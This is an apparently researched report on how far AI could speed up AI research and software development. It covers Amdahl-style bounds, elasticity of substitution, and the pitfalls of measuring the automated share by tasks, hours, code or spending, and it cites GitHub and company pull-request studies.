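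The bound is the product of two gains. The first, 1/(1−*p*), is 10 here and comes from moving the whole staff to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much human labour. The second, (1−*p*)^(−σ/(1−σ)), comes from using abundant AI work in place of some human work. It is 1 at σ = 0, 10 at σ = 0.5 and 37 at σ = 0.61. If the staff could not move, for example because engineers lacked the experience to choose experiments, the company would get only the second gain, which means no speedup at σ = 0.

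### How much AI labour it takes

No company has unlimited AI labour. The table shows research capacity, as a multiple of what the staff could do alone, when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks.

| σ | AI labour worth 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 0.67 | 11 | 73 | 296 | 1,070 |
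| 0.83 | 11 | 82 | 533 | 760,000 |

At σ = 0.61, AI labour worth 100 times the staff gives a capacity of 68, less than a fifth of the bound. The first term in the brackets is 0.9^1.639 × 100^(−0.639), or 0.0443, and the second is 0.1^1.639, or 0.0229. Their sum is 0.0672, which gives 68 when raised to the power −1.564.

Capacity can never exceed the staff plus the AI labour, so for any value of σ, a company can pass the tenfold limit only if its AI labour is worth more than nine times its staff. If AI labour equalled the staff, a company with a 90 percent automated share could at most double its capacity. The elasticity affects capacity less than it affects the bound in the last column. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.83 multiplies the bound by more than 7,000, but with AI labour worth 100 times the staff, it raises capacity only from 55 to 82.

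Forecasts expect companies to have very large amounts of AI labour. The *AI 2027* definition of a superhuman coder, which Newman quotes, has a company using 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The agents would then supply 900 times as much labour as the engineers. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers, working 50 times as fast as NormalCorp's 4,000 people, supply 2,500 times as much labour. Both figures are assumptions about future systems.

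Tadepalli's *X* covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Progress also doesn't speed up in proportion to capacity, because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli uses the formula mainly to work out when progress would become self-sustaining, which also depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. The larger numbers in the table assume that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of work becomes. But a company might replace some human judgement by running ten times as many experiments, and then gain almost nothing from the next thousandfold increase.

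### Jones's account of bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones studies the same problem for research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He considers a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on people and machines. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). The parameter is another way of writing the elasticity, with σ = 1/(1−θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

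Jones writes that Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1 (equivalent to σ = 0.5), while in Tadepalli's model it appears at σ = 0. Both are right because they average different things. Amdahl's formula is a harmonic mean of the speeds at which the parts of a job run, which gives θ = −1. Tadepalli averages amounts of labour and lets staff move to the tasks that need them. Moving staff is enough to produce the tenfold gain, so σ = 0.5 adds a second factor of ten. A reader who takes "Amdahl's law" to mean σ = 0.5 could therefore expect a limit of 10 where Tadepalli's model gives 100.

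In one of Jones's examples, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of 1.5, but with θ = −1 Jones gets 2.25, the square of 1.5, because the laboratory also moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, and the rest still need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the speedup falls to 1.44.

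Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over human tasks. If AI is infinitely good at its tasks, progress per dollar is 4 times as fast when it takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast when it takes over 90 percent. The 225 is Tadepalli's bound of 100 at σ = 0.5, multiplied by the 2.25 from better machines. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it was. Jones concludes that widening the range of tasks AI can do matters more than making it extremely good at a few.

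Jones cites tools that already far exceed human ability as evidence that bottlenecks are strong. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly speeds up one step in drug design but on its own does little for drug design as a whole. These examples are evidence against a σ of 1 or more, because an almost infinite improvement in an important task should then have made progress explode. They do not show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.7, because each tool covered only a narrow set of tasks, for which even a fairly high σ allows only modest gains.

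### The evidence on σ

According to Tadepalli, no one has estimated σ for AI research itself, so modellers borrow values from elsewhere. Three models of AI-driven economic growth use 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, based on estimates of how well capital replaces labour across whole economies. The 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, which allows a range from 0.17 to 0.83. With an automated share of 90 percent, the bound on the speedup runs from 16 to 760,000 across that range.

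Jones's evidence is closer to research. In earlier work, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. But those estimates are based on differences between people who worked together, so they measure how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. A laboratory with thousands of AI coders for every human researcher may work quite differently.

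The only estimates from AI companies that Tadepalli cites measure how easily computing power and research staff replace each other. Whitfill and Wu, in a 2025 paper, got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would mean the two replace each other easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies fixed proportions. These estimates bear only indirectly on Tadepalli's σ, which describes AI labour rather than the computing power used for training and experiments. Two reasonable ways of counting the same input gave opposite answers, which is a good reason to distrust any single value.

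The one piece of evidence from inside a laboratory is an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Kwa takes this as evidence that σ is above zero, since with fixed proportions the extra code would have had no use. The rise does not show how far above zero σ is, and the case is weaker if much of the extra code had little value.

### What would make σ low or high

The gap between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If results from small models hold at full scale, AI workers can run many small tests and save the large ones for the best ideas. If effects appear only in the largest models, small tests do not help. Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disagreed about this. One suggested that improvements found in small brains, such as those of rats, probably carried over to human brains. Another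 thought that beyond some point, researchers learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size.

The value of σ also depends on how easily a laboratory can tell good work from bad. When it can score results automatically, AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the best, so trial and error replaces some of the judgement needed to pick good ideas at the start. In Anthropic's April 2026 test, for example, Claude agents worked to a rubric that people had written. It did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which shows the difficulty with small experiments. Where quality is a matter of taste, as in creative writing or advice, someone has to read the output. Newman doubted that a laboratory could quickly improve its models at such tasks if it could not evaluate them, however fast the rest of its research went.

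σ is lower when a single mistake can ruin the whole result. Jones suggests asking whether failure at one critical step would make the project fail. A bug in the data for a large training run can waste the run, and extra analysis of the output will not recover it. Mistakes do less damage in work on scaffolding, the software that surrounds a finished model and helps it use tools, because each test takes few resources and a bad idea wastes only the time spent trying it.

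AI researchers interviewed by Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* described several ways abundant AI labour could save computing power. AI workers could remove subtle bugs, monitor experiments constantly and stop unpromising ones early. Laboratories could also favour improvements that need no large experiments. The interviewees thought such labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty, and some expected little gain from better experiments.

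Many of these methods take time to adopt. A laboratory that gets a new AI system still has its old plans and division of work, and it may at first use the system only to do the old tasks faster. It can substitute more automated work for human work once it has built automatic tests, redesigned its experiments and retrained its staff. The elasticity of substitution is therefore probably higher over a few years than over a few months, and a laboratory whose automated share rises quickly may stay close to Amdahl's limit at first.

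## How do the size and weighting of tasks change the automated share?

Amdahl's limit, and the higher bounds that apply when AI work can partly replace human work, both depend on the automated share, *p*. The examples so far set *p* at 90 percent, but a laboratory has to measure it by dividing its research into tasks, deciding which tasks count as automated and choosing how much weight each one gets. Each of these choices can change the measured share by tens of percentage points, even when AI does the same work.

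### Steps, tasks and projects

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 tasks, each with ten one-hour steps. AI does nine steps of every task and a researcher does the other one. The automated share is 0 percent if it counts only tasks that AI finishes without a human, 90 percent if it counts steps, and 100 percent if it counts tasks that AI leads, meaning that AI does most of the work while a person supervises.

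The correct value of *p* in Amdahl's formula is 90 percent, because 1 − *p* is the fraction of the original hours that people still have to work, which in this laboratory is 100 of 1,000. Using 0 percent would imply no speedup, although each task now takes a tenth of the human time, and using 100 percent would imply that the speedup has no limit, although researchers still have to work those 100 hours.

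Anthropic's two figures, 26 percent and more than 90 percent, also differ only because the tests differ. Neither measures the remaining human hours, so neither can be used directly in Amdahl's formula.

The size of the unit matters most when AI has to finish the whole unit alone. The table assumes that the steps AI cannot do are spread randomly across the work and that all steps take equally long.

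| Steps that AI can do | Ten-step tasks with no human step | Fifty-step projects with no human step | Limit on the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 1,000 |

A laboratory in the first row could truthfully report a share of 90 percent, 35 percent or half a percent. If the human-only steps were all in one tenth of the tasks, the share of whole tasks automated would also be 90 percent. The share of whole units automated therefore depends on where the human-only steps are as well as how many there are.

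The unit can also change as AI improves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls the smallest piece of work a step and the smallest piece that a person handles a task. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. When AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, the five steps become three tasks, because the data scientist now handles the data, analysis and report as one piece. AI performs 60 percent of the steps, but only 40 percent without human involvement, and it takes part in one of the three tasks. A laboratory that redrew its task list this way every year could not compare its counts from one year to the next.

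### Counting tasks and counting hours

Tasks differ greatly in length, and AI tends to master short tasks before long ones. If AI takes over 90 one-hour tasks and people keep ten 20-hour tasks, the automated share is 90 percent by count but 31 percent by hours (90 of 290), and the speedup can be at most 1.45 times (290/200). If AI took over the ten long tasks instead, the automated share would be 10 percent by count and 69 percent by hours, and the limit would be 3.2 times.

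The gap is also large in real data. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's tests of AI models, along with the times METR recorded for skilled people. Three quarters of the tasks took people less than 1.3 hours. Only 15 took longer than four hours, but those 15 account for 74 percent of the total time. An AI that could do every task of up to four hours and nothing longer would automate 84 percent of the tasks but only 26 percent of the hours, which would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times.

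In a METR study of 246 coding jobs done by 16 experienced open-source developers, the same cut-off gives an automated share of 91 percent by count and 68 percent by hours. The gap is smaller here partly because METR asked the developers for jobs of at most two hours, which left out most of their long projects.

The work that people keep can also be harder than the work AI takes over, even if it looked the same beforehand. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work such as reviews, notes that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more labor than average. It cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can leave people with difficult monitoring and intervention. If AI handles 90 reviews that used to take an hour each, and people keep ten that take five hours each, AI has automated 90 percent of the reviews but 64 percent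 of the labor. The paper therefore measures exceptions by their share of the original labor, and compares the labor needed for a similar workload before and after automation. Without a similar workload, an organisation that used the saved hours to take on more projects would appear to have saved nothing.

### Why current staff time misleads

Companies can find out how their staff spend their time today more easily than how they spent it before AI, but automation reduces the hours spent on the tasks it affects. In the 100-hour project, people originally spent 90 hours on tasks that AI now does. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of that time, they now spend 9 hours on those tasks and 10 on the human-only ones, so the automated tasks make up 9/19, or 47 percent, of current staff time. If the AI's work needs no checking, those tasks make up zero percent.

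With *k* for the checking time as a fraction of the old time, the share by current hours is:

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

The next table applies this to the same project. By original hours, the share is 90 percent in every row.

| Checking time, as a fraction of the old time | Human hours left | Share by current hours | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 28 | 64% | 3.6 |
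| 10% | 19 | 47% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 8% | 9.2 |
| None | 10 | 0% | 10 |

As the AI becomes more reliable and people check its work less, the project goes faster, but the automated share weighted by current hours falls. Someone who followed only this share would wrongly conclude that people were taking work back from AI.

Current hours can be used in Gustafson's formula, S = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*, because it starts from the time a job takes now. With *q* at 47 percent and a task speedup of 10, it gives the correct speedup of 5.3, while Amdahl's formula gives 1.7. In the last row of the table, *q* is zero and *s* is infinite, so even Gustafson's formula gives no answer, and the laboratory would need to know how long the work used to take.

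Weights from before automation avoid the drift, but they go out of date because new tasks, such as reading the logs of AI agents, have no original hours. Weights could instead come from estimates of how long today's work would take by hand, but these give too much weight to work that is only worth doing because AI makes it easy, such as the tenth variant of an experiment. Economists who measure inflation face a similar choice between the goods people bought in the past and the goods they buy now. A laboratory could calculate the share both ways, and the gap would show how much its work had changed. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic weights the 378 categories of work in its index by staff time, so the index would drift if the company updated the weights as automation proceeded.

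Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, including how staff spend their time. Software would sort researchers' on-screen work into research activities, such as writing code or designing experiments, and interactions with AI, such as prompting it and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift towards the interactions as strong evidence of automation. In the 100-hour project, though, the share of time spent interacting with AI rises from zero to as much as 82 percent, then falls back towards zero as checking gets quicker, so a low share could mean very little automation or a great deal. Chan and colleagues also warn that the software would miss mental effort and thinking done away from the computer, and that time can shift simply because a company changes its priorities.

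Another proposed metric is a regular survey in which researchers estimate how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task and how many hours a week it saves them. This would supply the missing task speedup, *s*. It has a similar weakness, because researchers may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer consider it part of their job. The survey would then miss the tasks that AI does best, along with any new work that automation creates.

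### Shares of code and of spending

The most widely quoted shares are of code, which is only one kind of work. Anthropic's figure is more than 80 percent, and Alphabet reports that AI generates 50 percent of Google's new code. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI takes over 80 percent of that time, it has automated 40 percent of their hours, and the limit on the speedup is 1.7. If the 80 percent is instead the easier lines, which took only half of the coding time, the automated share is 25 percent and the limit is 1.3.

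AI may also write longer programs than people would. If AI takes over half of a project's code and uses three times as many lines as people did, it writes 75 percent of the lines, although it has replaced only half of what people used to write. Chan and colleagues do not include AI's share of the code among their metrics.

One proposed measure, the capital share, is a company's computing costs for research and development divided by its total research and development spending. Companies already have these figures for budgets and taxes. As AI takes over work, spending should move from salaries to computing.

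But computing costs also rise for other reasons. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million a year on staff and $700 million on computing, a capital share of 70 percent. If it doubles its computing to train a bigger model, the capital share rises to 82 percent without any automation. If AI replaces half of the staff at negligible cost, the share also rises to 82 percent. Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at how a company divides its computing between training, experiments, AI for its own staff and AI for customers. Growth in computing for the company's own staff, especially relative to customers, would suggest automation, while growth in training would not. This breakdown can also mislead, because more efficient models need less computing for the same work.

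A narrower measure is AI's share of what a laboratory spends on AI labor and researchers combined. This share can fall as AI gets better. If researchers cost $100 an hour and AI does an hour's worth of their work for $20, the 100-hour project costs $1,800 in AI labor and $1,000 in human labor, so AI's share is 64 percent. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, its share drops to 15 percent, although it does the same work. A laboratory would probably respond by using more AI, but the share would still fall as long as the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which tasks whose productivity lags take up a growing share of the total cost.

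The number of research staff is equally ambiguous. Chan and colleagues expect automation to reduce it eventually, but it could stay high or even rise while people do the work that delays the rest. They also warn that a company could automate almost all of its research and still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the overall direction. Its metrics would then be high even though research had not sped up much. Automating that last activity might speed up research dramatically and barely change the metrics. Weighting tasks by their original hours does not solve this problem, because automating a last activity that took 1 percent of the hours would only raise the share from 99 to 100 percent.

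### Steps that depend on one another

All of these shares are sums that treat each task as independent. Some economists instead use O-ring models, in which a poor result on one task lowers the value of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task. If nine tasks are perfect and the tenth is half as good, the whole output is worth half as much.

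In the O-ring model, a worker has a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones and does them better. For example, a worker with ten hours for ten tasks spends an hour on each. Once machines do nine of the tasks, the worker spends all ten hours on the last one. In Amdahl's formula, the last task still takes one hour, so the project finishes sooner. In the O-ring model, the project takes as long as before, but the result is better. Weighting tasks by current staff time would then give an automated share of zero, since the worker spends every hour on the human task.

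Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the benefit of automating one task depends on which others a company has automated, and that a company may do better to automate several together or none. They argue that indices that add up the automation risk of individual tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another. The automated share of AI research is also a sum over tasks, so it has a similar weakness as a guide to the speed of research.

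The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues developed their model from a 2025 draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), which already treated production as a sequence of steps that companies group into tasks and jobs. In the 2026 model, a person can do a step by hand, or can ask AI to do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a check only at the end. The paper calls this a chain. If each attempt takes *t* of a person's time to request and check, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for a chain is:

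*t* / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The person repeats the request until every step succeeds. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check.

One example in the paper has four steps. Two are hard for AI, which succeeds at them 30 percent of the time. Each takes 6 units of time by hand and 3.5 to check. The other two are easier, with a success rate of 70 percent, and each takes 8 units by hand and 6 to check. No step is worth giving to AI on its own, because even an easy one would take 6/0.7, or 8.6 units, against 8 by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain with one check, which takes 6/0.49, or 12.2 units, instead of 16 by hand. The total falls to 24.2 units, about 1.16 times as fast.

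AI's abilities are the same in both cases, but the automated share is zero in one and 57 percent of the original time in the other. Scattered steps gain less because every return to a person requires another check or a step by hand. Demirer and colleagues measure the scatter with a fragmentation index. When all checks take equally long and no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, the part of the index that depends on the order is the expected number of separate runs of successful AI steps:

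(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) − (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ)

Suppose two steps each have a 90 percent success rate and two each have a 10 percent rate. The expected number of runs of consecutive successes is 1.73 if the two kinds alternate and 1.09 if the reliable steps come first. Each run needs a check, so grouping the reliable steps cuts the expected number of checks by more than a third.

Giving AI a whole chain of steps can save time even if AI does one of them badly. In another of the paper's examples, the chain has a long step that AI almost always gets right, then a step it gets right only 30 percent of the time, then an easy step. Choosing the faster method for each step separately gives AI only the last one, and the work takes 35.4 units of time instead of 39 by hand. Giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 units, even though the person has to ask about four times on average. AI's share of the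 original time rises from 21 to 100 percent, and the speedup rises from 1.1 to 2.5.

The automated share can therefore jump while AI improves gradually. In a two-step example, the company first uses AI only for the easier step, which is 57 percent of the original time. Once the AI is reliable enough, using it for both steps in a chain takes less time, and the share rises to 100 percent. At the switch the two plans take equally long, so the jump of 43 percentage points does not change the speedup, which stays at about 1.35. The speedup grows afterward because each further improvement in the AI helps with both steps. It reaches 3.1 when the AI's success rate is 99 percent on the easy step and about 90 percent on the hard one.

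Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on which tasks people give to Claude and in descriptions of business processes. They found that AI does neighbouring steps together much more often than chance would predict. A given kind of step is more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the steps around it, and processes use AI less when their AI-suited steps are scattered than when the same number are closer together. These are correlations, and the data are not about AI research. For ordinary occupations, a language model had to work out the order of the tasks, although the results held up when the researchers varied the method.

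AI research does seem to have a suitable run of steps between choosing the question and interpreting the results: writing an experiment's code, debugging it, launching the run and monitoring it. But in the model, checking the end of a chain takes no longer when the chain is longer, and the check catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues note that the benefit remains even if each step adds some checking time. The assumption that checks catch everything is harder to defend in research, where a bug in the data can produce a plausible result. If a researcher has to inspect the data and the code as well as the final figures, a chain saves much less time.

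### From time horizon to automated share

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly the automated share grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If one knows how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, one can calculate from a rise in the horizon how much more of the work AI has taken over.

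The formula is:

1 − *p* = F × (*h*/*h*₀)^(−*k*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *h*₀ is a starting length, which Tadepalli sets at four hours. F is the fraction of work hours in tasks longer than *h*₀. The tail index, now written *k*, describes how quickly work hours decrease as tasks get longer. When the horizon doubles, the human-only share shrinks by a factor of 2^*k*, whatever the horizon was before.

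Tadepalli's estimate of *k* is 1.31, so each doubling automates 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. An automated share of 90 percent becomes 96 percent, and Amdahl's limit rises from 10 to 25. The table shows results for further doublings and for the lowest and highest values in Tadepalli's range.

| Doublings of the horizon | *k* = 0.52 | *k* = 1.31 | *k* = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, limit 10 | 90%, limit 10 | 90%, limit 10 |
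| One | 93.0%, limit 14 | 96.0%, limit 25 | 97.3%, limit 37 |
| Two | 95.1%, limit 21 | 98.4%, limit 61 | 99.3%, limit 134 |
| Three | 96.6%, limit 29 | 99.3%, limit 152 | 99.8%, limit 488 |

According to METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, a laboratory's automated share would rise from 90 to 96 percent in a little over four months. Some of that growth came from more computing power. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of it to better software, which implies a doubling time of about 285 days for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

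The mapping rests on four assumptions:

- A task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes a human expert.
- A model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
- Each task counts in proportion to its human hours, as in Amdahl's formula.
- Above four hours, the spread of hours follows a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of the remaining hours.

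The most doubtful assumption for AI research is that a task's length alone decides whether an AI can do it. Choosing a question or judging a surprising result may take an hour and still be beyond an AI that can write code for a week. If such tasks made up 5 percent of research hours, longer time horizons alone could never raise the automated share above 95 percent or the limit on speedup above 20 times.

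The sharp cut-off at the horizon is also a simplification, because a model by definition fails at half of the tasks of that length. Tadepalli uses only the horizon's growth rate, which METR researchers found to be the same whether they require success half the time or 80 percent of the time. But people still have to find and repair the failures, which lowers the task speedup.

There is little data on long tasks. Tadepalli fits the tail to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five have a measured length, and Tadepalli leaves out the other 26. Missing long tasks probably make the tail look thinner than it is, which would make *k* too high. The estimate of *k* also depends on where the tail begins. Starting at two hours gives 0.73 and starting at one hour gives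 0.52, whereas a true Pareto distribution would give about the same value each time.

With Tadepalli's central estimate and the 74 percent of hours in tasks longer than four hours, the formula gives an automated share of 90 percent at a horizon of about 18 hours, almost exactly the length of the longest task in the sample. The rise from 90 to 96 percent therefore depends entirely on tasks longer than any that people completed in the sample.

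METR's tasks also differ from everyday research. They have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness, and the average task has 3.2 of them. Compared with METR's tasks, research hours may be much more concentrated in projects that take weeks or months.

The length of a task depends on how researchers divide the work. A 20-hour task is too long for an AI with a 10-hour horizon. If a researcher can split it into two independent 10-hour tasks, the AI can do both, and the automated share rises although the AI has not changed. The time the researcher spends splitting the task and combining the results counts as human-only work.

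## How much faster do software projects finish when AI writes most of the code?

Software development is the best-measured case of work with a high automated share. AI writes most of the code at some companies, and developers' tools record each step. The main studies count what developers produce or time individual tasks rather than whole projects, and the gains they report shrink as the measure gets closer to finished software.

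Developers save their work in commits, which are small bundles of changes. They submit one or more commits as a pull request for colleagues to review and merge into the project's main code. From time to time, they package the code as a release for users.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed over the next 30 weeks. They chose developers from a year earlier because those who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

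The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
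| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column contains the paper's best-known result, that commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. This result adds up effects from different groups of developers, so no single group achieved all of it. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. The comparable figure for commits, without agents, is a rise of about 145 percent.

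Each figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 50 to 100. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, so the most active developers gained much less than the average. Some of the gain may also come from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, made 23 percent more commits in the long run.

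Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each stage: fitting code together, reviewing it and making design decisions. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor *A*, the next stage's output rises by:

[*w* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *w*)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *w* is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. The values *w* = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete data best. With autocomplete, lines of code rose by a factor of 3.28. The formula predicts that this would produce 1.55 times as many changed files, and the measured figure was 1.51. At the last stage, it predicts 9 percent more releases, and the measured increase was 10 percent. With these values, even unlimited code would raise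 releases by only about 9 percent if AI helped with nothing else. Releases rose 20 percent with supervised agents, which fits the idea that the agents also help with later stages.

The elasticity of 0.25 is lower than any value economists have used in the three growth models Tadepalli cites. Using it in Tadepalli's formula for research capacity would cut the limit for a 90 percent automated share from 366 to about 22. But Demirer and colleagues' elasticity is not the same quantity as the one in Tadepalli's formula. They also call their model highly stylised, and it does not let developers move the time they save to the stages that need it.

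They also counted outputs without recording hours, so the small rise in releases could have other explanations. Releases may have become bigger. If commits rise much more than releases, the average release contains more changes, which a count of releases doesn't measure. The effect on releases also built up gradually after adoption and may not have reached its full size after 30 weeks.

Weak demand is a third possibility, and app store data make it more plausible. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings by then grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or users have no more attention to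 give. If users' attention is scarce, faster reviewing or testing would not help, so scarce attention would not be a bottleneck in Amdahl's sense.

Slow adoption cannot explain the gap between commits and releases, because both figures describe developers who had already adopted the tools. It does lower totals for the whole industry. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier on GitHub code and estimated that AI wrote only 29 percent of Python functions in the United States.

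### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records, which it shared on condition that it not be named. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as written by AI.

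Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times. This rise also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting it with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. The effect was about 12 percent at first and grew as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

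The median pull request in the study grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gave developers a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features rose faster than the total. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was. Conditions were unusually good, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, compared with 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant.

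Much of the pressure fell on code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These figures imply that the number of human reviews with comments rose by only about two thirds while pull requests tripled. By a rough calculation, if the company had insisted on comments for 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more of them than they did, output could have grown by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3.1. Human review was a bottleneck in Amdahl's sense, and the company got past it by doing less human review per change.

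So far the company has seen no obvious decline in code quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and problems with long-term maintenance.

After the mandate, individual AI-written pull requests took about 22 percent longer from first commit to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Almost all of the extra time was spent waiting for a reviewer or in review. The time from first commit to opening the pull request was only about 3 percent shorter. These figures leave out any time that AI saved before the first commit.

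### The share and task speedup behind a doubling

Solving Amdahl's law for the automated share gives p = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − 1/s), where S is the overall speedup and s is the speedup on automated tasks. The table uses this formula to show which combinations of p and s would produce the company's results, for both the main estimate and the raw increase. It treats pull requests as a measure of work done.

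| Overall speedup | Share needed if AI is instant | Share needed if AI triples task speed | Task speedup needed if the share is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 (main estimate) | 32% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 2.09 (raw increase) | 52% | 78% | 2.4 |

The company's 90 percent cannot be used directly as *p*, because it is a share of pull requests and *p* is a share of hours. If AI had taken over 90 percent of the developers' original hours, the main estimate would imply that it made that work only 1.5 times as fast, once the time people spent on instructions and checking is counted. More likely, AI took over a smaller share of the hours and sped them up more. Suppose writing code used to fill half of a developer's week, and AI now does 90 percent of it. The automated share is then 45 percent, and a task speedup of 3.3 would give the main estimate.

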